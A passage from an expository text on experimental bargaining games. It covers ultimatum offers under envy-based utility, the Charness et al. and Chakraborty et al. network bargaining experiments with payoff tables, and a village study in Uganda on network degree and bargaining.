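Even a somewhat worse offer may not justify refusing. If she offers him 20, he offers her 10 and both accept, she earns 90 and he earns 110. If she refuses his offer, she earns 80 and he earns 20. With a = 1 and b = 0.6, her utility is 70 if she accepts and 44 if she refuses, so she accepts, although in the two-player game she would refuse any offer below a third of the total. Only the most envious type, with a = 4, would refuse his offer.

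Letting people propose to some partners and respond to others would separate the two explanations. Everyone would still have both roles and equal status, but a low offer would give the responder less than that proposer. If people started rejecting low offers again, they must be comparing themselves with each partner, and equal status overall would not be enough to make them accept.

The two experiments also differed in other ways. In the one with both roles, players saw their partners' earnings as well as their choices, and the researchers recruited only students who had not taken courses in game theory or economics. Partners could also retaliate by refusing offers from someone who had refused theirs. These differences are unlikely to explain the fall in minimums from 36 to 10, but nobody randomly assigned people to play one role or two. Two earlier single-round experiments found that proposers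 demanded more when people played both roles, and a third found that they demanded less.

### When a player can close only one deal

On all these networks, every link could produce a deal in every round. Taking one offer never meant giving up another, so a responder with seven links had no more alternatives than one with three. In many markets a link is valuable because it is an alternative, as a second job offer is to somebody who can take only one job. Two experiments studied networks where links are alternatives, one in *Bargaining and Network Structure* (Charness, Corominas-Bosch and Frechette, 2005; journal version 2007) and the other in *A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks* (Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues, 2010).

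| Experiment | Deals each player can close | How people make offers | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, fixed networks | One on every link, in every round | One offer to all linked responders | Both players earn nothing on that link in that round |
| Charness and colleagues | One | One proposal to all linked players, with the two sides taking turns | The other side proposes next, with 100 points less to divide |
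| Chakraborty and colleagues | A set limit, often one | A separate offer on each link, from either side at any time | Bargaining goes on until 60 seconds are up |

Charness and colleagues ran 15 sessions in Barcelona. Each session put seven people in two separate groups, one with two sellers and one buyer and the other with two sellers and two buyers. Sellers began by proposing how to divide 2,500 points, and each buyer could accept one proposal. A pair that agreed left the game, and the others went on for up to five or six rounds. Anybody without a deal at the end got 200 points. After four such games, the experimenters added one link between the two groups, and the participants played six more.

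Theory predicts that the lone buyer in the first group takes everything except 200 points, as in other games with competing proposers. In the second group everybody can find a partner, so each pair should split the money almost evenly. Adding a link joins the groups into a network of seven people, four sellers and three buyers, so one seller must go without a deal. Whether this hurts all four sellers depends on where the link is.

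If the link connects the lone buyer with a seller from the second group, nothing should change. The two sellers in the first group still have only that buyer to sell to, and the sellers in the second group already have two buyers, so they have no reason to compete for a third who has two sellers bidding for her. But if the link connects a seller from the first group with a buyer from the second, that seller can avoid competing for the lone buyer by making the second group's buyer a better offer. The second group's sellers must match it, and competition spreads until every seller earns only 200 points.

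The table shows average payoffs for deals made in the first round, after the experimenters added the link, in sessions where everyone in the second group was linked to both people on the other side.

| Player | Link from lone buyer to seller 3: theory | Actual | Link from seller 2 to buyer 2: theory | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 (first group) | 200 | 396 | 200 | 982 |
| Seller 2 (first group) | 200 | 331 | 200 | 784 |
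| Lone buyer (first group) | 2,300 | 1,974 | 2,300 | 1,482 |
| Seller 3 (second group) | 1,300 | 1,264 | 200 | 934 |
| Seller 4 (second group) | 1,300 | 1,288 | 200 | 757 |
| Buyer 2 (second group) | 1,200 | 1,217 | 2,300 | 1,407 |
| Buyer 3 (second group) | 1,200 | 1,236 | 2,300 | 1,374 |

The first kind of link left the second group's payoffs almost unchanged. The second kind moved money from that group's sellers to its buyers, as predicted, but by much less than expected. Seller 4's average payoff fell from 1,262 to 757 even though she was not part of the new link. The difference between the two kinds of link is significant even when each session counts as a single observation (p = 0.002).

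Sellers in the first group did better after the second kind of link, although in theory they should still have got 200. Sellers 3 and 4 did not raise their offers to the buyers as much as the competition warranted. Seller 2 could therefore win buyer 2 with a moderate offer, which left seller 1 with less competition for the lone buyer.

Before the link, the lone buyer got 59% of the money in first-round deals, far below the predicted 92%. That is close to the 58% that lone responders in Zurich accepted from two competing proposers in the first round. In both experiments, the share rose with experience.

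In some sessions, the second group lacked one of its four links, so one seller and one buyer each had only one possible partner. In theory this should not matter, because everybody can still find a partner and the players with two links gain nothing by leaving the others out. But in the first four games, the seller with one link earned less on average than the other seller, with 1,082 points against 1,333 in four of these sessions and 1,119 against 1,261 in the other four. Charness and colleagues think that having a single link makes people feel weak.

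People were also less willing to accept an offer if earlier players in the same position had received more. Participants changed positions between games and saw every deal on a board, so they could learn what each position usually earned. *Communication networks in markets* reports a similar result for buyers and sellers who hear about past deals through their own contacts. Its model predicts that a group's deal depends crucially on its least connected members, so groups do better when they have many links and no member has far fewer than the rest. A laboratory test with groups of six supported these predictions.

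#### Larger networks and faster bargaining

Chakraborty and colleagues ran 54 one-minute games on networks of 36 people. Each linked pair could share $2 if they agreed on how to divide it. On each link, both people could change the share they demanded at any time, and when the two demands added up to 100%, one of them could close the deal.

The best-known theory for such networks, by Cook and Yamagishi, starts from each player's outside option, the most she could get from somebody else. A pair should first cover both outside options and then split the rest equally. Suppose B has links to A and C, who have no other links, and each player can close only one deal. If A keeps anything in a deal with B, C can offer B slightly more, so B ends up with practically the whole $2. If B may close two deals, A and C no longer compete, and B splits each $2 equally. Raising B's limit lowers her share of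 each deal from nearly 100% to 50%, but she earns about $2 in total either way.

Real bargaining went in these directions but did not reach the extremes. Players with more links tended to get a larger share of each deal, and players allowed to close more deals tended to get a smaller share. People rarely closed a deal that gave one side almost everything, and more than a third of all deals were equal splits. They closed more than 85% of possible deals. Most of the missing money was lost because pairs could not agree on a split, and a smaller part because people paired up in a way that left others without a partner.

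A player's earnings also depended on people she had no link to. She did better when her partners' other partners had many links, because those people had alternatives and were harder to win over, so her partners needed her more. One of the networks tested this with two sets of players who had the same number of links, and whose partners also had the same number of links, so any difference had to come from further away. On the networks with fixed roles, a responder could also affect people she had no link to, but through her stubbornness rather than her number of links. A stubborn responder raised the offers that her proposers made to everybody else.

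Positions in a laboratory network are arbitrary, whereas people in real networks have earned or inherited theirs. In *The Effect of Network Degree on Bargaining*, D'Exelle, Gutekunst and Riedl combined a two-person bargaining experiment in 24 Ugandan villages with data on who traded with whom. To isolate the effect of having many trading partners, they varied whether the two bargainers learned each other's identity. The results only partly supported their predictions about the number of links. Comparing named with anonymous pairs removes the effect of a well-connected person's own habits, but a name can tell a villager about the other person's wealth and reputation as well as their trade links.
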